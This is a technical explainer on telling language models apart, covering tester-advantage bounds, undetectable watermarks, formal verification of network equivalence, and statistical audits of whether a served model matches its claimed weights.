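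This improvement can't go on forever. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of log V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and no model has a loss below zero. If every step uses a tester with an advantage of at least ε, there can be at most 4k·log V/ε² steps.

#### Why nobody needs to find the tester

The improved model is only slightly larger than the old one, so if a useful tester exists, the best network of the next size up must have a noticeably lower loss. A developer can therefore train the best network of each of the two sizes and compare their losses. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), no tester within the limits has an advantage above ε against the smaller network. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.00025 per token.

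The loss can fall by more than the threshold only a limited number of times. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a range wide enough that fewer than a tenth of the choices are followed by such a fall. So there is at least a 90% chance that two sizes are enough. If they aren't, the developer continues to larger sizes.

For a fixed vocabulary and testers with up to ℓ nodes (the neurons of a recurrent network), the final model's size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and doesn't depend on document length.

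Cao and Vempala keep the model this small by copying only the nodes that hold the network's memory at each step. The improved model uses the second set of nodes as scratch space, so it can remember the text so far while it tries out possible continuations. Running two complete copies of the old network would also work, but would roughly double the size every time.

#### The cost in size and time

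The bound is polynomial, but it can still be enormous. For a vocabulary of two tokens, passages of ten tokens, testers with up to 1,000 nodes and ε = 0.1, the first network to train has between about 130 billion and 16 trillion nodes, using the constants in the proof.

The running time is much worse. To adjust the probability of the next token, the improved model adds up the probabilities of all possible k-token continuations. Each improvement therefore multiplies the running time by at least the number of such continuations. In the example, the theorem's upper bound is more than 10^13,000 steps per token. The exponent grows roughly with k²/ε², so the bound rises quickly for longer passages.

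Cao and Vempala argue that some training data make a long running time unavoidable. Suppose each document contains a large number followed by its prime factors. A tester can quickly multiply the factors and check that they are prime. A model that receives only the number has to find the factors, which most cryptographers believe no ordinary computer can do efficiently. For other kinds of data, shortcuts may make it unnecessary to go through every continuation.

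#### What the theorem leaves out

All the passages begin with text from the training distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee for unusual prompts, or for text the model generates beyond k tokens by continuing its own output.

The advantage is also an average. If a model writes nonsense after one in every hundred beginnings and is perfect after the rest, no tester has an advantage above 0.01, even if those few beginnings are the ones that matter most.

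The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss for its size, measured on the whole distribution. Developers train on a finite set of documents with gradient descent, which may stop at a worse network. Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents are needed. Their theorem is about recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers.

The theorem compares a model with its training data, but the hybrid argument extends it to pairs of models. If two networks are each within ε of the same data for some class of testers, they are within 2ε of each other for the same testers and prefixes. This holds even if the networks have different architectures and separate training runs.

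#### A bound from the difference in loss

Cao and Vempala also give a simpler bound that holds regardless of the tester's computing power. If a model's loss per token is δ higher than that of a perfect model of the data, then every tester that reads k tokens has an advantage of at most √(kδ/2). Nobody knows δ exactly for training data, because nobody knows exactly how predictable human text is.

The same bound applies to a compressed model and its original. The original, rather than the training data, now supplies the text, and δ is the average of log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to each token. Anyone who can see both models' probabilities can estimate δ from a sample of that text. If δ is 0.001, no tester that reads 20 tokens has an advantage above 0.1. For 200 tokens, the limit is about 0.32.

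This is a much stronger statement than equal benchmark scores, because it covers every test that could be run on the passage. But it still concerns an average over the original model's text. A sample may also miss rare tokens that the compressed model gives far too little probability to, and these can make the true δ much larger than the estimate.

### Undetectable watermarks

A watermark for a language model is a hidden pattern in its output that lets someone with a secret key recognize the text. In 2024 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir published a watermark and proved it undetectable. Without the key, no efficient tester can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with more than a negligible advantage, even after sending many prompts of its choice. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) uses a similar condition for a watermark that carries a one-bit message.

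The scheme changes only how the model makes its random choices. It represents tokens as strings of bits. Suppose the next bit should be 1 with probability 0.7. An ordinary sampler can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and output 1 if u is below 0.7. The marked model instead computes u with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to every efficient tester without that key.

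The proof replaces the function's outputs with truly random numbers, which would give the marked model exactly the same output distribution as the unmarked one. An efficient tester that could tell the two models apart could therefore tell the function's outputs from random numbers, which by assumption no efficient tester can do.

Someone with the key can recompute each u and check whether the text fits. Suppose a text contains 100 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the model. All 100 bits of a marked text match the recomputed numbers, while an unrelated text matches with probability 2^−100. The key therefore raises the tester's advantage from almost 0 to almost 1.

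The function's numbers must vary from reply to reply. If u depended only on the position in the reply, the model would always give a repeated prompt the same answer, and a tester could notice this by asking twice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid this by generating the start of each reply with ordinary randomness. Once that part is unpredictable enough, the scheme uses it as an input to the function, so different replies almost always get different numbers.

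The watermark also needs unpredictable text. If the model is nearly certain of every token, almost any value of u leads to the same output, and the key holder has nothing to detect. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) explicitly assumes unpredictable text for a scheme in which the developer can publish the detection key. The scheme's output is indistinguishable from plain output only for testers who don't have that key.

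The marked and unmarked models can have identical weights, because the watermark is in the program that samples from their probabilities. Comparing the weights would then show no difference, but a tester who reads the sampling program may find the key.

The strength of the proof depends on the function. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) uses functions whose key selects log n positions in an n-bit string. Each function returns 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and noise makes some of the answers wrong. With n = 1,024 and ten positions, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible keys. This number grows faster than any polynomial in n, but far more slowly than 2^n. A watermark can therefore satisfy the formal definition and still need a large n to be safe in practice.

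### Black-box and white-box distinguishers of trained models

A black-box distinguisher of two models sends inputs to one of them and can choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. It then returns 1 or 0. A white-box distinguisher receives the model's weights as its sample.

For two fixed models with different weights, the white-box task is trivial because the distinguisher can store one weight on which they differ and check it. A white-box distinguisher can therefore easily tell networks A and B apart, even though they compute the same function.

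The models can also come from two random procedures, such as two ways of training, and the distinguisher then has to guess which procedure produced the weights. Suppose one procedure starts from A, the other from B, and both randomly shuffle the two neurons before releasing the network. Each procedure then releases each ordering half the time, so every white-box distinguisher has an advantage of 0.

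Randomness can also hide a difference from black-box testers. Suppose a network is like C, except that its dip is at a random place between 0 and 10 and covers a fraction 2^−n of that range. A tester that sends N inputs has at most an N/2^n chance of finding the dip. For n = 100 and a billion inputs, this is below 10^−20. The tester with 3.01 built in no longer helps, because its designer had to choose the input before knowing where the dip would be. A white-box tester can still work out the location from the biases.

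Under cryptographic assumptions, models can differ on some inputs even though no efficient tester, black-box or white-box, can tell them apart.

### Whether the assumptions still stand

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. If P = NP, they don't, because an efficient algorithm could then find a key that produces the observed outputs. AI systems have recently overturned several beliefs about what computers can't do efficiently, so it matters which assumption a proof relies on.

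The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not by itself break pseudorandom functions. The new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time. A formula that describes a modern cipher also has far more variables than the key has bits, so trying every key is usually faster than running the algorithm on the formula.

Lattice problems, which underlie many newer cryptographic systems, have changed more. In one of the best known, learning with errors (LWE), an algorithm must distinguish linear equations with small random errors from equations with random answers. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are more efficient versions whose equations have a repeating structure. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack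 and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

The attack solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which here means about n^(log n). For n = 1,024, n^(log n) is 2^100, compared with 2^1,024 for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps. Real running times also include large constants. A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the current US standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

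The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which is longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't give a polynomial-time quantum tester a non-negligible advantage. But Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, no longer counts the structured problems as hard for quantum computers, and expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured ones. This seems reasonable, since people who rely on a hardness assumption usually want an attack's running time to grow much faster than n^(log n).

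Anthropic found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they are only slightly faster than exponential. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that these are secure.

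This is good news for proofs that use unstructured lattices to show that models are indistinguishable. The watermark of Christ, Gunn and Zamir doesn't need lattices, because it can use any pseudorandom function.

There may be other attacks the public doesn't know about. On December 2, three US government agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's lattice results. Until the details are public, outsiders can't check whether the discoveries affect a function that a particular watermark uses. Neither the hybrid argument nor Cao and Vempala's theorem depends on a cryptographic assumption, so the discoveries don't affect them.

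## Proving two networks equivalent with verification software

Random sampling can easily miss a rare difference such as the dip in network C, and a small advantage doesn't rule one out. Verification software can rule out such differences by proving that two networks agree on every input in a stated region. It searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the claim, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. If it finds one, anyone can run both networks on that input and see the difference. If it proves that none exists, the claim holds for the whole region. Often it runs out of time before reaching either result, as one would expect for a coNP-complete problem.

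### The two properties, stated formally

Let f₁ and f₂ be two networks and X a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels are within 0.01 of those in a particular photograph. The networks are ε-equivalent on X if

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

The double bars stand for a measure of the gap between two lists of outputs. Most tools take the largest gap in any single output, but some add the gaps up. If ten outputs each differ by 0.08, the largest gap is 0.08 and the sum is 0.8, so anyone claiming ε-equivalence has to state the measure as well as ε.

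The networks are top-1 equivalent on X if

argmax f₁(x) = argmax f₂(x) for every x in X,

where argmax is the position of the largest output, and therefore the predicted class.

The first section showed with three classes that neither property implies the other. Two classes are enough. Take these classifiers, for inputs x between 0 and 1:

- f(x) = (x, 0.5)
- g(x) = (x + 0.02, 0.5)
- h(x) = (10x, 5)

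The outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.02, so f and g are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.05. But at x = 0.49, f picks class 2 and g picks class 1. f and h pick the same class on every input, but they are not ε-equivalent for this ε, because their first outputs at x = 1 are 1 and 10.

Soltanalian (2026) notes in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* that a bound on output differences guarantees the same decision if it fits inside the decision margin, which is the winner's lead over the runner-up. If every output changes by less than ε, a lead of 2ε is enough, because the winner loses less than ε and the runner-up gains less than ε. For f and ε = 0.05, the lead is at least 2ε = 0.1 for all inputs up to 0.4 and from 0.6 upwards, so ε-equivalence guarantees the same class on 80% of the input range.

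### One constraint problem for both networks

Eleftheriadis and colleagues turn both networks and the claim into a single list of constraints for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula with arithmetic in it. Each neuron gets a variable z for its value before ReLU and a variable h for its value after. The ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

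Both networks share input variables. The last constraint is the negation of the claim, for example that some pair of outputs differs by at least ε. Any solution is then an input on which the networks differ. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the networks are equivalent.

For networks A and C, with x between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.1, the solver might return x = 3.01, where A gives 1 and C gives 0. The two networks have seven neurons in total, so there are 128 combinations of "on" and "off", but only five can occur in this range. In larger networks, the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially, and a proof has to cover all of them.

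Eleftheriadis and colleagues tried this with the solver Z3 on a laptop. They compared classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. In 19 of 20 checks on pairs with different layouts, Z3 found an input on which the two networks differed within two minutes. It could also prove that a network was equivalent to an exact copy of itself, even with 5.6 million parameters, though this took about 25 minutes.

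Networks that were only nearly identical were much harder to prove equivalent. When one weight in a network of 7,960 parameters was changed, Z3 took 30 seconds to prove the two versions ε-equivalent and failed to prove them top-1 equivalent within ten minutes. When two weights were changed, it could prove neither in that time.

Mixed-integer solvers use a similar encoding, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU. They can also maximize a quantity, so the tool MILPEquiv can find the largest radius around an input within which two networks remain equivalent. Teuber and colleagues' 2021 paper describes it as working well on small cases, such as two digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLU neurons in total.

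NNEquiv, the tool from that paper, pushes a whole set of inputs through one network and splits the set wherever a neuron switches on or off. It then does the same with each piece in the other network. On every final piece, both networks are linear and easy to compare. The networks can have different layouts, but very similar networks cause trouble. If a neuron and its slightly rounded copy switch at almost the same place, the tool has to split the set twice and handle a very thin piece in between, where numerical errors are more likely.

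### Carrying the difference through the layers

Differential verification, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced in 2020, takes advantage of the similarity between the two networks. The software goes through both networks layer by layer, tracking a range for each neuron's value and a range for the difference between each pair of matching neurons.

Suppose a value is v₁ in one network and v₂ in the other, and the next layer multiplies it by w₁ and w₂ respectively. The difference between the results is

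w₁v₁ − w₂v₂ = w₁(v₁ − v₂) + (w₁ − w₂)v₂.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that comes from this layer's weights. Any difference in biases is added to these. Both terms are small if the networks are similar.

ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If the difference before ReLU is between −0.02 and 0.05, it stays in that range. If it is between 0.01 and 0.05, it may shrink to 0, so the range becomes 0 to 0.05.

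Take a network with two hidden neurons and a slightly altered copy, for inputs x between −1 and 1:

- Original: p = ReLU(1.02x), q = ReLU(0.98x + 0.5), output 2p − q
- Copy: p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x + 0.5), output 1.9p − q

| Value | Original | Copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| p before ReLU | −1.02 to 1.02 | −1 to 1 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| p after ReLU | 0 to 1.02 | 0 to 1 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| q before ReLU | −0.48 to 1.48 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
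| q after ReLU | 0 to 1.48 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Output | −1.48 to 2.04 | −1.5 to 1.9 | −0.06 to 0.16 |

In the last row, p contributes 2 times its difference plus 0.1 times its value in the copy, which gives a range of −0.04 to 0.14. Subtracting the difference in q widens this range to −0.06 to 0.16. The networks are therefore ε-equivalent for any ε above 0.16. The actual gap at x = 1 is exactly 0.16, so no smaller upper limit would be correct.

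Without the last column, the software would have only the two output ranges. Subtracting one from the other gives −3.38 to 3.54, which is useless here. The calculation has to allow for the original reaching its maximum while the copy is at its minimum, even though both receive the same input.

Teuber and colleagues built the tool VeryDiff on this idea in 2024. It replaces plain ranges with zonotopes, which store each value as a linear expression in the inputs, plus error terms for the ReLUs that could be either on or off. If x lies between −1 and 1, plain ranges only show that x − x is between −2 and 2, while linear expressions give exactly 0.

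A verifier still needs to bound the difference between two networks directly, because the error terms don't cancel when it analyses each network separately. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows this with two copies of one small network. Separate analysis can't rule out a difference between the copies, whereas bounding the difference directly gives exactly 0.

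If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region and checks each half separately. A newer tool, SABRE, splits instead on whether the difference between two matching neurons is positive or negative, which tightens the bound on that difference after ReLU. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested SABRE on 817 problems and found that it solved more of them than methods that split on individual neurons, and did so faster. Their problems compare one network on two nearby inputs, but the same kind of split could be tried on two networks.

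### Results for ε-equivalence

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on two sets of pruned networks, with a limit of two minutes per query. One set came from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 5 inputs. The other came from a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For the digit networks, each query covered either a small change to every pixel of an image or any change to between 15 and 24 chosen pixels.

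| Tool | ACAS Xu, 306 queries: proved / refuted | Digits, 701 queries: proved / refuted |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 / 153 | 352 / 62 |
| α,β-CROWN (general verifier) | 121 / 150 | 175 / 110 |
| Marabou (general verifier) | 110 / 109 | 10 / 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 / 142 | 0 / 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 / 3 | no full run |

VeryDiff settled nearly all the ACAS Xu queries but left 287 of the digit queries open. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit queries, probably because it begins with a dedicated search for counterexamples.

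The clearest evidence for the method comes from comparing VeryDiff with and without differential bounds. It proved 352 of the digit queries with the bounds and 23 without them. On ACAS Xu, the bounds made almost no difference (150 against 149), so the benefit seems to depend on the number of inputs.

Larger changes to a network make equivalence harder to prove or refute. Teuber and colleagues also pruned 21% or 51% of the weights in digit classifiers with up to three layers of 1,024 neurons, then trained them further. VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 queries, refuted 310, and left about three quarters undecided.

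These proofs assume exact arithmetic. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available equivalence verifiers has a principled argument that its results hold under floating-point rounding, so they left quantized networks out of their tests. Other tools specialize in quantization. QEBVerif compares a network with its quantized version, and Huang and colleagues (2024) split the constraint problem for such a pair across a computing cluster.

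### Why top-1 equivalence needs a margin

Differential bounds took extra time to compute without helping to prove top-1 equivalence, so VeryDiff proved slightly fewer queries with them. For pruned digit classifiers, it proved 885 of 1,199 queries with the bounds and 895 without them. For the retrained classifiers, it proved 1,401 of 2,400 with the bounds and 1,433 without them.

Two classes are enough to show why. Let m₁ be the lead of class 1 over class 2 in the original network, and m₂ its lead in the new one. If differential verification shows that the two leads differ by at most d, then m₂ is at least m₁ − d. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where m₁ is barely above zero, but there we know only that m₂ is at least about −d, which doesn't rule out a change of class unless d is zero. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification in general, whatever shapes it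 uses to store the bounds.

If the original network's lead is at least t, then m₂ is at least t − d, so any d up to t is small enough. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a property based on confidence, the probability a classifier gives to the class it picks. The new network f₂ is δ-top-1 equivalent to the original f₁ on X if it picks the same class as f₁ on every input in X where f₁'s confidence is at least δ.

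Classifiers usually calculate confidence with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If a class has a confidence of at least δ, its score exceeds every other class's score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and 4.6 for δ = 0.99.

With more than two classes, the converse doesn't hold. If there are five classes and the top one leads each of the others by 2.2, its confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 0.69. VeryDiff checks the lead, so it sometimes includes inputs on which the original network's confidence is below the threshold and reports one of them as a counterexample.

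### What the confidence-based property gives up

Top-1 equivalence is usually false over large regions, because pruning nearly always moves the boundary between classes a little. The confidence-based property excludes inputs near the boundary, so it can hold over regions that aren't tied to particular examples. Teuber and colleagues tested it on regions extending up to three standard deviations from the average in every input feature.

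In exchange, the new network may do anything where the original's confidence is below δ. If the original's confidence never reaches 0.9, for example, every network is equivalent to it for δ = 0.9. The property also assumes that the original's confidence is meaningful, and Teuber and colleagues explicitly treat the original as trustworthy.

It isn't an equivalence relation either. Suppose that, on every input, network A outputs "cat" with confidence 0.95, network B outputs "cat" with confidence 0.6, and network C outputs "dog" with confidence 0.95. With δ = 0.9, B is an acceptable replacement for A, and C is an acceptable replacement for B, but C can't replace A. The order of comparison also matters, because B can't replace C even though C can replace B.

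The test networks classify particle jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Networks that filter collisions in real time have to be very small, so pruning is attractive. The test networks had 16 inputs, 5 classes and two to four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons, with at most about 8,000 parameters. Teuber and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the neurons, trained the networks further and checked 1,600 queries with a limit of ten minutes each.

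VeryDiff proved 77 of these queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18, hence the reported 327% improvement. On the queries that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. That median comes from at most 18 queries, and α,β-CROWN ran on a single processor thread, although it is designed to use graphics processors. I would not expect the same speedup on other hardware or other networks.

Of the 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples, so most of the equivalence claims were false. Some of the pruned networks were also poor replacements for the originals. The accuracy of one fell from 74.8% to 36.9% after it lost half its neurons and was trained for another epoch. VeryDiff proved 77 of the 173 queries without a known counterexample, or 45%.

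The differential bounds helped most at moderate confidence levels. For one network with 10% of its neurons removed, VeryDiff proved the property for δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without differential bounds, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes. For δ very close to 1, the property covers so few inputs that verification without differential bounds works nearly as well. The benefit also shrank as the weights of the two networks differed more, and as the number of hidden layers rose from two to four.

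### Guarantees for most of a region

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) keeps the tolerance on outputs but does not require it to hold everywhere. Two networks pass if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the region, so an input drawn uniformly from the region satisfies the tolerance with probability at least γ. γ measures how much of the region the guarantee covers, although the paper calls it a confidence level.

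The tool SimCert uses differential verification to find two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks' outputs from below and above. It then bounds the probability that either function leaves the range from −ε to ε. An earlier method, PROVEN, does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and can give a tighter bound when the variance is small, as it usually is for compression errors.

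Li and colleagues give an example with one input x, uniform between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.5. The lower function is 0.09x − 0.45 and the upper one is 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the networks agree within ε on 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. Direct calculation guarantees 77.8%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556. These inequalities can therefore give much weaker guarantees than exact calculation, though exact calculation is harder with many inputs.

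The largest test used image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 23 million weights. Li and colleagues pruned between 1% and 15% of each network and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. They measured the certified radius, the largest change to those pixels for which the guarantee holds:

| Pruned | ε | Radius, all inputs | Radius, 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 9% |
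| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19% |

Allowing exceptions for one input in 10,000 therefore permits a somewhat larger region. This may be worthwhile if inputs are random, but an attacker can look for the exceptions. Networks A and C differ by more than 0.1 on 0.18% of the inputs between 0 and 10, so they would meet the definition with γ = 99%, even though they differ by 1 at one point.

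Sometimes an engineer only wants to know whether a safety property still holds after a network is compressed. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses the proof for the original network. The tool records the smallest combinations of active and inactive neurons that the solver ruled out, then checks whether they are still impossible in the compressed network. This can save a lot of work, but two networks that both satisfy a property may still differ in every other respect.

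### The distance to language models

The smallest original Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, about 350 times as many as the largest network in the SimCert tests and about a million times as many as the particle-jet networks. It represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a text of 250 tokens enters the network as about a million numbers, compared with the 30 pixels that SimCert varied.

Depth is a further problem, because the bounds loosen at every layer. In SimCert's tests on digit classifiers, going from three layers to four cut the certified radius for 99.99% of inputs from 0.032 to 0.017. The Llama model has 32 layers, each with several steps. Transformers also multiply activations by one another, which feedforward ReLU networks don't do. Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

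Software can already compare two programs that run the same language model with the same weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares a model's implementations in two popular software libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Emerge looks for intermediate values that match in both programs, then tries to justify each match with a general rule. For example, one library may store a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped and use a different operation to compensate. Once Emerge has accepted a rule, it can apply that rule in every layer.

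Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers confirmed. An SMT solver proves some of its rules, but others are only checked with random tests because the code behind them is too opaque to analyse, so the result isn't always a complete proof. The method also depends on the two programs computing the same intermediate values. After quantization or pruning, these values differ almost everywhere, so there may be no exact matches for the method to use.

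### Writing down a region of text

Even a much faster verifier would need a precisely defined region of inputs to check. For images, a lower and an upper limit on each pixel's value can define this region. Text has no such obvious regions, since changing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A region can be a template with a list of allowed words for each gap. For example, a letter with gaps for a name, a date and a city has 36.5 million versions if the lists contain 1,000 names, 365 dates and 100 cities. At 1,000 versions per second, a computer could run both models on all of them in about ten hours, and the result would be as good as a proof for the next token on that hardware. A template with 20 gaps and ten choices for each has 10^20 versions, which only a verifier could cover.

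A verifier for continuous inputs could replace the choices in each gap with a box that contains the numbers representing every allowed word. A proof for the box would cover every version of the letter. But most points in the box don't correspond to any word, so the verifier might fail to prove equivalence because the networks differ on an input that no text can produce.

Developers usually care about regions such as "any question a customer might ask", for which nobody has a formula. They could train a classifier to recognize such questions and define the region as everything it accepts. The solver would then have to handle three networks instead of two, and the proof would not cover questions that the classifier wrongly rejects.

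A claim about whole replies needs an even larger region, which includes every prompt followed by every possible beginning of a reply. The tolerance also adds up with each token. Suppose a verifier proved that, anywhere in that region, no tester could distinguish the two models' choices of next token with an advantage above 0.001. By the hybrid argument, the advantage on 200-token replies could still be as high as 0.2.

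## Testing whether a served model is the model it claims to be

Verification software needs the weights of both networks, but people who pay to use a language model over the internet usually get only text. The provider may switch to a quantized or smaller model to save money, or add a watermark, a system prompt or further training, without telling anyone. Auditors therefore compare two samples of text to test whether the same model could plausibly have produced both.

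### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking a served model's identity as a two-sample test. The auditor sends each prompt on a list to the service several times and collects the same number of replies from a reference. If the model's weights are public, the reference can be a copy on the auditor's own machine. To find out whether a service has changed, the auditor can use replies saved earlier from the same service.

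The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt on the list, the two sources have the same probability of giving any particular reply. The auditor measures the distance between the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis if the distance is larger than chance would explain. To estimate the effect of chance, the auditor can pool the replies to each prompt, split them at random into two new groups and measure the distance again. If fewer than 5% of a thousand random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

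A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects when the two sources are the same. Its power is the probability that it rejects when they differ, which depends on how they differ. Its advantage as a distinguisher is its power minus its false-alarm rate.

### How the kernel fixes the test class

Gao and colleagues measure distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two replies are. For two sources P and Q and a single prompt,

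MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)]

where E stands for the average, y and y′ are independent replies from P, and z and z′ are independent replies from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the sources are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. For a list of prompts, the auditor averages the MMD over the list.

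Suppose k is 1 if both replies are correct and 0 otherwise. If P is right 80% of the time and Q 70%, the three averages are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56, so the MMD is 0.64 + 0.49 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.01, the squared difference in accuracy. Two models that are equally accurate on each prompt have an MMD of zero under this kernel, however different their replies are.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose P writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and Q writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. P and Q never write the same reply. But two replies from the same source match at one position on average, and a reply from P always matches a reply from Q at exactly one position, so the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, not how the tokens combine.

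| Kernel | What the MMD compares | Sources it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if both replies are correct | accuracy on each prompt | any with equal accuracy on each prompt |
| Number of positions with the same token | frequency of each token at each position | any that differ only in how tokens combine |
| Number of shared substrings | frequency of every substring | none |
| 1 if the replies are identical | probability of every whole reply | none |

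Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing a test class. The last two kernels can in principle distinguish any two different distributions, but the last one, which counts identical replies, is nearly useless with few samples. Ten 50-token replies to the same prompt will usually all be different, whether they come from one model or two. The Hamming kernel can miss some differences entirely, but it detects common differences with far fewer samples.

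### Llama services in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tested pairs of models they knew were different. They gave the models 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia passage to continue, and sampled an average of ten replies per prompt. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark. Its power was much lower for rounding from 32 bits to 16, a change few users would mind. The test also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though none of the prompts involved code.

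They then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each one of four Llama models as served by one of nine companies. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was.

The test can flag a service without identifying the cause. For example, Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference model's, which could be due to different weights or a lower sampling temperature. A large MMD distance also does not always accompany a large change in accuracy. On a set of programming problems, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD, partly because two services can fail the same problem in different ways.

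Complete substitution of one model for another is usually easy to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that sends five prompts 50 times each and compares the replies with a stored record of the claimed model. The test distinguished all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models from honest service. Even for the hardest pair, the average p-value was about 0.005.

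### One reply per prompt

A provider that receives the same prompt 50 times may guess that someone is testing it and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt only once and using prompts from real conversations, so the requests look like ordinary traffic.

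For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the service and generates 100 more on a local copy of the claimed model. The local model then scores all 101 replies. At each position it ranks every possible token from most to least likely, and a reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A reply whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores about 0.27. If the service's reply scores higher than 73 of the local replies, its percentile is 0.73. When the service runs the claimed model, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If it runs a model that picks unlikely tokens more often, they bunch towards 1.

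Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send a fraction of requests to a quantized model, and averaged the test's power over all fractions from zero to one. Each test used 100 replies from the service:

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
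| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

A test that ignored the replies and rejected 5% of the time at random would score 0.05. The rank test did essentially no better at detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, so a service running one of them would nearly always pass.

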